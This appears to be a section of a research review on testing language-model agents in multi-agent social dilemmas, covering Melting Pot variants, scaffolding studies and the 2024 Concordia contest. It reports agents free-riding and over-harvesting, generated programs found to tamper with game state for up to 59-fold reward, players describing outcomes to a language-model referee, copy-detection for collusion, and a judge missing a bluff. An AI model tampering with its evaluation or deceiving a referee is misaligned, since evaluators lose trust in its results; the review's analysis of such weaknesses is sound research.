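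In the Clean Up variant, an agent picks up two tools in succession. With four kinds of tool, there are 16 ordered pairs. Seven of these pairs each clean a certain kind of waste, and the other nine do nothing. The assignment changes between episodes, and there are 16 × 15 × … × 10 = 57,657,600 possible rule sets. In the Commons Harvest variant, an apple's value and how fast it regrows depend on its colour and ripeness in ways that also change.

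Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps under the same rules. They cannot communicate, but each keeps notes from one trial to the next. The software also records what each agent has learned about the rules and lists the available actions with their immediate effects.

When all five agents ran on the same model, nearly every model improved between the first and second trials of the Clean Up variant. Cleaning then became concentrated among fewer agents. The study measures this with the *effective number of cleaners*, 1 / Σᵢ sᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the cleaning. If one agent does 60% and the other four do 10% each, the effective number is 1 / 0.40 = 2.5. Some agents wrote in their notes that they could leave the cleaning to others. Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most and shared the cleaning most widely, but the effective number of cleaners fell in its teams too.

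In the Commons Harvest variant, every team ran out of apples before the trial ended. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard alive longest because its agents waited for apples to grow back. But from the third trial on, almost all of them concluded that waiting was not worthwhile. One agent, whose rivals were copies of the same model, wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

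The study then put one agent from each of five models on the same team, which is closer to a test with strangers. In the Clean Up variant, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning even though it noticed that others did not. It earned far less than in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. But the mixed team still collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. In the Commons Harvest variant, Claude stopped limiting its harvest, and the orchard died as quickly as with the weaker models. One agent's cleaning can benefit the whole team, but an agent that leaves apples on the tree cannot stop the other four from eating them.

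The partners in this test were four other current models, rather than characters chosen to represent different kinds of stranger, and each condition had only three episodes. The results give reason for caution about these particular mixtures of models, but they do not show which models would best handle defectors or reciprocators.

### How much of the work the scaffold does

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) shows that results can depend strongly on the choices a model is given. The models tested had roughly two to four billion parameters. When one of them had to choose individual moves in Clean Up, it fired the cleaning beam in 95.8% of 5,250 decisions and did nothing in the rest. It never turned to face the dirt, so the group earned no reward.

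The researchers replaced the moves with a menu of options such as "clean the dirt at (4, 5)", and a planner carried out whichever option the model picked. The menu left out options that would fail, such as delivering soup to a counter the agent cannot reach. They also trained the agents on the group's reward and gave each agent a small set of additional weights so that it could specialise. The table gives the group's results in three games for one of the models, Qwen3-4B.

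| Version | Clean Up (apples) | Overcooked (soups) | Commons Harvest (apples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual moves, untrained | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Individual moves, trained | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Menu, untrained | 0 | 0.2 | 76.6 |
| Menu, trained with shared weights | 0.1 | 2.3 | 90.4 |
| Menu, trained with separate weights | 93.3 | 6.8 | 95.7 |

In Commons Harvest, the menu alone accounted for about 80% of the final score. In Clean Up, the agents needed the menu, the training and the separate weights. These comparisons come from one training run each, but the full method also worked with three other small models over five runs. The menu sometimes used information from outside the agent's view, which would give these agents an advantage over ordinary Melting Pot agents.

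A higher reward did not always mean more cooperation. In an Overcooked kitchen where either cook could make soup alone, the trained pair often scored well because one cook did all the work. In Commons Harvest, training considerably improved the survival of the apple patches but hardly raised the reward. All the agents had trained together, so the study does not show how any of them would do with unfamiliar partners.

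### Writing a program instead of choosing moves

A language model can also write the whole policy as a computer program, much as the winners of the 2023 contest did by hand. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote Python programs for Clean Up and for Gathering, an apple-collecting game. Ten copies of the program played together, and the model used the results to revise its code three times.

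In Clean Up, the models wrote higher-scoring programs when their feedback included more than the average reward. A low average could mean that too few agents clean or that too many do, so Gallego added measures such as how equal the rewards were and how late in the episode agents were still earning them. With these measures, Gemini's programs earned 2.75 points per step for the whole group, compared with 1.79 without them. Claude's improved from 1.14 to 1.37. Each use of the cleaning beam subtracts a point in this version of the game, so the scores are not comparable with Melting Pot's.

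In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the prompts, feedback and helper functions that the program-writing model used, and kept the changes that raised the score. Gemini improved from a starting average of 1.93 points per step, and Claude Sonnet from 0.86, to between 3.1 and 3.2. When the goal was instead to help the worst-off agent, Claude Opus 4.6 introduced a cleaning rota. With Gemini writing the programs, the lowest return among the ten agents rose from below −80 to 290, and the group's total was only 1% lower than when Claude Opus 4.6 optimised for the total.

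A rota works because all ten agents run the same program, which can read the full game state and each agent's number. As Gallego acknowledges, this turns the social dilemma into a scheduling problem. An unfamiliar agent would not know the rota or have any reason to follow it, but Gallego scored the programs only in groups of identical copies.

*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, 2025) has language models write programs for multi-player games and keeps the better programs in a permanent pool. Such a pool could provide more varied practice partners if its programs really behave differently.

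Generated code also creates a security problem. When Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, it found five ways for a program to tamper with the game, which increased rewards by a factor of up to 59. Testers who accept generated programs have to prevent them from changing the game's state directly.

### What a language model may already know

Melting Pot's rule against training on the test bots is hard to enforce for a language model. Agapiou and colleagues published descriptions of the scenarios in November 2022, often including the best response, and the bots' code is public. The training data of a later model may include all of this. Cross and colleagues also name Melting Pot and the game in their prompts, which could help a model draw on any of this material it was trained on.

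Their results suggest that GPT-4 did not simply recognise the bots, since its rewards in Running with Scissors were near zero or negative until it had found a good hypothesis. But reading about the bots could still have made it easier to think of the right hypothesis. The prompt also helped by stating that opponents nearly always collect only one type of object before an encounter, and by suggesting that they might play the same way every time. These hints suit Melting Pot's bots but not unfamiliar partners in general.

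Other tests share this problem. A survey in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), lists contamination from training data among the weaknesses of existing tests of whether language models can infer what others think. Changing the rules, as *OpenSocialJax* does, prevents a model from remembering which tools clean the river. But the model may still have learned in training that players in Clean Up tend to free-ride. New rules also don't hide Melting Pot's published bots, and hiding those would require new bots.

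### The price of an episode

Language-model agents are also expensive to test. A 1,000-step episode with Hypothetical Minds cost about $10 and took 45 minutes. Most of Mosquera and colleagues' simulations with the full map cost between $7 and $16 and took 2 to 3.5 hours each.

The samples are so small because of cost. At $10 per episode, running all 30 scenarios 80 times would have cost $24,000 for one agent. With five episodes per scenario, the random error is four times as large as with the 80 used in the final of the 2023 contest. In the prisoner's dilemma scenario where the partner may be either a cooperator or a defector, Hypothetical Minds earned 40.6 ± 12.9 and ReAct 57.9 ± 13.0, so it is unclear which agent is better.

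Programs written by language models do not have this problem, because the model finishes writing them before the game begins. Researchers could run these programs against Melting Pot's bots as often as any other program, provided they first limit each program's input to the agent's own view.

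## Concordia and its 2024 contest for language-model agents

Concordia is a library for building games that take place entirely in language. Players describe in plain English what they want to do, and a *game master* decides what happens. The idea comes from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which one person narrates the world and everyone else plays a character. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the library mainly for simulating human societies and testing digital services on simulated users. Less than a year later, Concordia replaced Melting Pot as the basis of a NeurIPS contest.

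### What an agent is made of

A Concordia agent has a long-term memory, a growing set of English sentences about everything it has observed. The whole memory would not fit into a prompt, so *components* select from it. Each component keeps a short statement about one matter, such as "Alice is at work", and updates it by retrieving relevant memories and prompting the language model to summarise or reason about them. Some components are ordinary code; a hunger component, for example, can track how many calories an agent has eaten and when.

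Many agents have components based on three questions from the social scientists James March and Johan Olsen: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What would a person like me do in a situation like this?

If z is the list of all the components' statements and p is the language model, the agent acts and updates itself by

aₜ ~ p(· | fᵃ(zₜ)) and zⁱₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | fⁱ(zₜ, mₜ)),

where "~" means "drawn at random from". The functions f only arrange text into a prompt, and the simplest fᵃ joins the statements together. The left-hand formula gives the agent's next action, and the right-hand one gives the new statement of component i.

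The model predicts how a text about the character would continue. Neither formula contains a reward, and Vezhnevets and colleagues stress that these agents do not compare possible futures to find the best one. An agent pursues a goal only if the text suggests that it should, so designers in a scored contest have to write prompts that make the character play well.

### One turn of the game

The game master is built in much the same way, with its own memory and components. Its components describe the state of the world, including *grounded variables* such as money, possessions or votes, which ordinary code can track. It produces an event e from an attempted action a, and then an observation o for each player i who would have noticed the event:

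eₜ ~ p(· | fᵉ(zₜ), aₜ) and oⁱₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | fᵒ(zₜ₊₁)).

Here z stands for the game master's components. Suppose Alice has ten apples and two coins, and Bob has eight coins. In the 2023 design, Alice's turn would go as follows:

1. The game master updates its components and tells Alice what she is in a position to know, such as where she is and what she owns. It does not tell her how much money Bob has.
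2. Alice stores this in her memory, and her components update their statements.
3. The game master asks her what she does next. It can ask for free text, a choice from a list or a number.
4. Alice's model answers, "Alice offers Bob four apples for three coins."
5. The game master checks this attempt against the state of the world. It works through a series of questions, for instance whether Alice has four apples, and writes an event statement such as "Bob hears Alice's offer."
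6. The components update again, and Bob receives an observation. If any component reports that the episode is over, the game ends.

If Bob accepts on his turn, the inventory component changes Alice's totals to six apples and five coins and Bob's to four apples and five coins. If Alice had offered twelve apples, the game master should have told her she could not.

Version 2.0 of the library, released in July 2025, made the game master an *entity*, a named container for components, like a player. It also added *engines* that control whether players act in turn or at the same time. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, explain that a designer can now leave the game master's language model unrestricted, restrict it with hard-coded rules, or combine the two. They distinguish users who want a good story, users who want a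 realistic simulation and users who want a fair test. For a fair test, the modular design makes it easier to find out why an agent fails. If an agent keeps failing in negotiations, for example, a researcher can replace only its planning component.

Version 2.4.0 followed in March 2026 and added an engine that lets players act at any time, as on social media, according to Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026). The United Nations University (UNU, 2026) built a no-code interface on this version, making two small patches to the game master. The 2024 contest ran on version 1.8.9, so its results come from the older design.

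### Strangers in a text world

The contest kept Melting Pot's division between a substrate and a background population. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* writes a scenario as

G = ⟨E, ρ, m⟩,

where E is the substrate, ρ is the strategy of the bots and m is the mode, resident or visitor, with the same purposes as in Melting Pot. Unlike in Melting Pot, the substrate has no rewards of its own. The score s(G, π) belongs to the scenario as a whole and depends on the tested strategy π.

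The bots represent common human types, such as naive altruists, stubborn people and those who cooperate only if others do. Some are much simpler than the tested agents. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025) mentions "puppet" agents with fixed responses and a "paranoid" supporting character. Fixed responses are useful in a test because they are more predictable than a language model's improvisation.

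Designers also did not know which character their agent would play. Each copy received its own life history, with memories, personality traits and a social position, so the same submission might play a fruit seller in one game and a village elder in the next. The organisers call this a "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment about choosing the rules of a society without knowing one's place in it.

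### The five settings

- **Pub Coordination.** Friends choose which pub to go to. Each has a favourite but also wants company, and a pub may turn out to be closed. Players can talk before they decide. In the code, the payoffs can depend on who is friends with whom.
- **Haggling.** In the town of Fruitville, two to four merchants bargain over the price of fruit in several rounds. A later version lets them choose which fruit to trade as well.
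- **Labor Collective Action.** Workers decide each day whether to strike or work. If enough of them strike, the boss comes under pressure to raise everyone's wages, but strikers lose their pay in the meantime. A labour organiser is also among the characters.
- **State Formation.** Raiders threaten two villages, whose elders negotiate an alliance. The elders also need the support of influential people at home, and the villages then have to contribute to the common defence.
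- **Reality Show.** Contestants play small games with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt. They discuss strategy before each decision.

The stories also serve to disguise the underlying games. Vezhnevets and colleagues warned in 2023 that simply asking a language model to play the prisoner's dilemma is not a valid experiment, because its training data includes many papers about the game. Many researchers think hiding the same incentives in a different story makes the experiment valid, but a capable model may still recognise the dilemma.

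### Do agents gain only through mutual benefit?

The organisers wanted agents to gain only through mutual benefit, so they first divided the strategies in each setting into cooperative and uncooperative ones, following Thomas Schelling's work on yes-or-no choices in groups. They then chose bots that agents should benefit from cooperating with.

The organizers' protocol scores an agent by the share of players who cooperate, but they based the contest scores on each agent's individual return because they reasoned that an agent had to cooperate skilfully to earn a high return. That assumption holds better in some scenarios than in others.

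In a strike example with invented numbers, five workers each earn 2 a day, or nothing on a day they strike. If at least four strike on the first day, the boss pays everyone 5 on the second. The table shows what one worker earns over the two days.

| Other workers who strike | This worker strikes | This worker keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 |

If everyone strikes, each worker earns 5, compared with 4 if nobody does. But a worker who stays on the job while the other four strike earns 7. This temptation has little effect on the test in resident mode, because most of the workers are copies of the same agent, and if they all keep working, they all lose the rise. But a visitor among four workers who are set on striking would score highest by staying on the job. The organisers acknowledge that agents had short-term reasons to defect, but write that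 defecting "typically" reduced an agent's own performance.

Haggling has a similar problem. If an apple costs the seller 1 coin and is worth 5 to the buyer, any price in between benefits both, and an agent that refuses every deal gets nothing. But the price only divides a fixed gain of 4 coins. A seller earns 3 coins by selling the apple for 4, but only 2 by selling it for 3. The return therefore rewards hard bargaining, which isn't cooperative, as well as cooperating to reach a deal.

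Some of the final scenarios were not meant to reward cooperation. The organisers included uncooperative bots to check that agents could protect themselves, and wrote that the test contained many chances to exploit irrational behaviour.

### The rules of the contest

The contest ran from September to November 2024 and offered $10,000 in prizes. Of 197 participants, 25 teams submitted a final agent. They did not supply a language model. Every agent ran on Gemma 2, an open model from Google with nine billion parameters, and teams wrote only the scaffold around it. Written as a formula, an agent was

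π = LLM(f(o)),

where f is the team's code, which turns observations o into prompts. The organisers chose one model for everyone so that teams could not win by paying for a better one, and limited how often an agent could call it at each step.

During development, teams could submit once a day and test their agents in public scenarios. The final evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios, which were new versions of the same five settings with different places, times, bots and numbers of players. Agents therefore faced unfamiliar partners and stories, but not an entirely new kind of problem.

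### A mean score of 0.426

The organisers rescaled each scenario's returns using its theoretical minimum and maximum, so the scale did not depend on which agents took part. On this scale, the average agent scored 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. The average was close to 0.9 in one scenario and above 0.5 in several, but below 0.5 in most.

A player who treats others fairly may be unable to reach the theoretical maximum score. If the maximum for the apple seller assumes a price of 5 coins, a seller who splits the gain evenly with the buyer scores only 0.5. An average of 0.426 therefore does not mean that agents found 43% of the opportunities to cooperate.

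A comparison with the *rational agent*, a ready-made agent that comes with the library, is easier to interpret. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, 15 submissions did better than the best baseline, and the published Elo table also ranks 15 above the rational agent. But in a statistical analysis that allows for differences between scenarios, only five were clearly better. Most of the others were about as good as the baseline or significantly worse. Months of work on the scaffold therefore made little measurable difference for most teams, at least with this language model.

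### What agents found difficult

Before the contest, the organisers tagged each scenario with the abilities it seemed to require. They then estimated how much each tag changed the expected score. The tags for persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered it by 10 to 20 percentage points.

The tags overlap with the settings, though. This is how the organisers assigned them:

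| Tag | Pub | Haggling | Labour | State | Reality Show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | yes | | yes | yes | yes |
| Negotiation | | yes | | yes | |
| Calculation | | yes | yes | | yes |
| Discouraging antisocial behaviour | | | yes | | yes |
| Coordination, hidden information, social networks | yes | | | | |
| Convention following | | | | | yes |

Every setting except Haggling has the persuasion tag. If the scenarios inherited the tags of their settings, the estimated effect of persuasion is largely a comparison between Haggling and the other settings. Similarly, an effect attributed to the coordination tag could equally be an effect of the Pub Coordination setting. The organisers used a model that allows for correlations between tags, but with 14 scenarios from five settings, no model can completely separate the tags' effects.

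The ability profiles, made with the method Tešić and colleagues used for the 2023 contest, suggest something similar. The best agents differed most from the rational agent in persuasion, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The importance of persuasion makes sense in the strike example, where an agent that strikes alone earns 2 and one that first persuades three others to join earns 5.

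### Five ways to rank the entries

The organisers ranked the agents by Elo and checked the result with voting rules, which treat each scenario as a voter that ranks the agents. They used three:

- **Copeland's method** compares every pair of agents. An agent gets one point for each opponent it beats in a majority of scenarios and half a point for each tie.
- **Ranked pairs** lists these victories from the clearest to the narrowest and accepts them in that order. It skips any victory that would create a cycle of agents that beat one another.
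- **Iterative maximal lotteries** looks for a random mix of agents that no single agent would beat on average. The agents in the mix take the top level, and the method repeats the search with the rest.

The table shows each finalist's rank among all 26 agents in the evaluation, and then among the six in the final. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Agent | Elo | Lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Final, Elo | Final, all voting rules |
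|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 6 | 4 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4 | 5 |
| cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 5 | 6 |

MegaMind was first or joint first under all four methods. Its Copeland score of 25 out of 25 means that it beat every other agent head-to-head. Ranked pairs should therefore have put it alone at the top, but it tied with super_agent, which suggests that the two calculations did not use exactly the same comparisons. Under the lottery method, super_agent (weight 0.43), cgcal (0.25) and an agent that missed the final (0.31) share the second level. Such a split usually happens when there is a cycle among the agents.

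A fifth, experimental method treated each run of a scenario as a separate vote. It ranked fluffyagent first and cgcal, the eventual winner, thirteenth. The differences between the leading agents were evidently small. MegaMind's lead of 24 Elo points over cgcal corresponds to a 53% chance of beating it. Even the 176-point gap between the best and worst agents gives the best only a 73% chance of beating the worst.

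### The final round

For the final, the organisers replaced their own bots with the leading entries, which played with each other. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities* gives the number of finalists as five in some places and six in others. The sixth is the rational agent, which the results table lists alongside the five submissions.

Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, won the contest with his agent cgcal. Under Elo and all three voting rules, cgcal came first, fluffyagent second and the loss-aversion agent third. MegaMind fell from first to last on Elo, below the baseline, but ranked fourth under the voting rules.

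MegaMind did best with the unfamiliar agents the designers supplied, but it was not a good partner or rival for agents from other teams. The organisers do not explain this collapse. MegaMind was designed to pick a personality that would counter its opponents, which may work better on simple bots than on other contest entries.

### How the entries worked

All five finalists used the scaffold to make a small model reason in a fixed order before it acted.

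- **cgcal** looked for common ground between the other players while keeping its own expected profit in view.
- **fluffyagent**, by Avinaash Anand K, first built a structured description of the world and the other agents from what little it had observed. It then reasoned about this with a prompt in the style of a trusted adviser, with ideas from game theory, and combined everything to choose an action.
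- **The loss-aversion agent**, by Hyeonggeun Yun, gave each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the one with the smallest expected loss. The idea comes from behavioural economics, which has found that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.
- **super_agent** considered each player's character and state of mind, then followed a cautious strategy adapted to the scenario.
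- **MegaMind** chose among several "expert" personalities according to what had happened so far.

Two of the five were explicitly cautious, as was the agent that finished sixth in the evaluation, which chose options that reduced risk. An agent that avoids its worst outcomes may be well suited to partners it knows nothing about. But other entries with similar ideas did worse. Another loss-aversion agent came joint seventeenth, and several agents that reasoned about other people's beliefs or feelings finished in the middle or near the bottom.

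Some teams tried to recognise teammates and treat them differently, the approach that had won the 2023 contest. Secret AIgent had a mechanism for detecting copies of itself, and Sherlock changed its strategy when it found potential colluders. They came 20th and 23rd of 26. The approach had more ways to fail in conversation. A hand-written program can reliably detect a line-up at a wall, but a nine-billion-parameter model has to give the signal, recognise it in another agent's words and remember how to respond.

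### A language model as referee

Melting Pot uses program code to decide whether a player has eaten an apple, whereas Concordia may use a language model to decide whether two people have reached an agreement, which adds a second source of error to the test. The organisers list Gemma 2 as the only model needed to reproduce their results, so it apparently ran the game master as well as the players. That would make the game master no more capable than the players.

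The release notes record some of the difficulties. Shortly before the contest opened, the developers changed the game master's prompt so that it would equivocate less often, and added an option to stop its inventory component from increasing the amount of an item. Less than a week before the final deadline, they fixed a mistake in the payoff code that had hidden outcomes from some players on certain steps. In February 2026, they fixed another error that had treated repeated identical actions, such as cooperating in every round of a repeated dilemma, as duplicates and dropped them. The game master could therefore respond to out-of-date information. Version 2.4.0 added a way to switch off observations written by the language model, because they could leak information.

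Free text also makes manipulation possible. A player could write "Alice sells Bob the apples, and he gladly pays eight coins", which describes an outcome instead of an attempt. The game master has to notice that Bob has not agreed to anything. The contest version included a reasoning step meant to account for other players' agency, but that step relied on a language model's judgment.

Designers can reduce these risks by having agents choose from a list at important moments and computing the result in code. Concordia's payoff components make this possible, but *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities* also describes a "language model-based reward model" in every setting, so the scores may have depended on how a model interpreted events. Random errors in interpretation would mostly add noise. A consistent preference for, say, polite or confident language would be worse, because it would reward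 agents for style.

The organisers also had a language model summarise the agents' behaviour and rate it from 1 to 5 for traits such as fairness and empathy. Agents with higher ratings tended to earn higher returns. Such ratings need checking, as one published summary shows. In Haggling, a seller named Maeve tells a customer that she paid two coins for each of her bruised apples, then offers them for one and a half coins each, and later for one and a quarter. The summary praises her flexibility and her "pragmatic agreement". Maeve was either selling at a loss or bluffing about what she had paid, in which case the model failed to detect the deception.

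### How far the results reach

Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher in development than in the final evaluation. The organisers suggest that the agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios. If so, the final evaluation detected the overfitting, as a held-out test should, but its low scores are weaker evidence of what language models can achieve. Participants also complained that the organisers changed the evaluation model partway through, which made their earlier results harder to use.

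The most serious limit is the model, Gemma 2, which came out in the summer of 2024 and was small even then. Participants found it hard to make agents do what they had just said they would do, and sometimes the model produced nothing relevant to the game. Such failures lower the score for persuasion or coordination without showing that the agent was bad at either. Models have improved greatly since, so the average score of 0.426 does not indicate how well current agents would do.

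The ranking of scaffolds may not last either. Having a small model list its options and score each one compensates for weaknesses that a stronger model may not have, and could even make the stronger model perform worse. Some teams compared Gemma models of different sizes during development, but the published contest results cover only one model. They cannot show whether cgcal's search for common ground would still win with a better model, or whether the rational agent would catch up.
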